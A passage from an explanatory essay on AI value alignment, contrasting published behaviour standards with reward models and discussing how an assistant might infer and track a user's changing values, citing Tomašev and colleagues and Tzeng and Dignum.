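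Standards also change. Many doctors used to think it right to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient, and most now think it wrong. But people can read a published standard, argue about it and revise it, which is much harder to do with the scores in a reward model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Tomašev and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 version contrasts predictable rules with adaptable judgement, and they expect a model with good judgement to cope better with new circumstances. In their simulations, however, different communities become more alike if developers apply one set of values to everybody.

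Even with a well-chosen standard, an assistant still has to work out what its user values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells them to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. An assistant that learned only from the employee's behavior during that time would conclude that they care little about honesty. It could apply the restored-costs test by waiting until the negotiations end and seeing whether the employee becomes open again. But an assistant that updates slowly also holds people back when their values really have changed. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues use, raising λ reduces this lag, but it also makes the assistant quicker to mistake a few weeks of discretion for a change in what the employee values.
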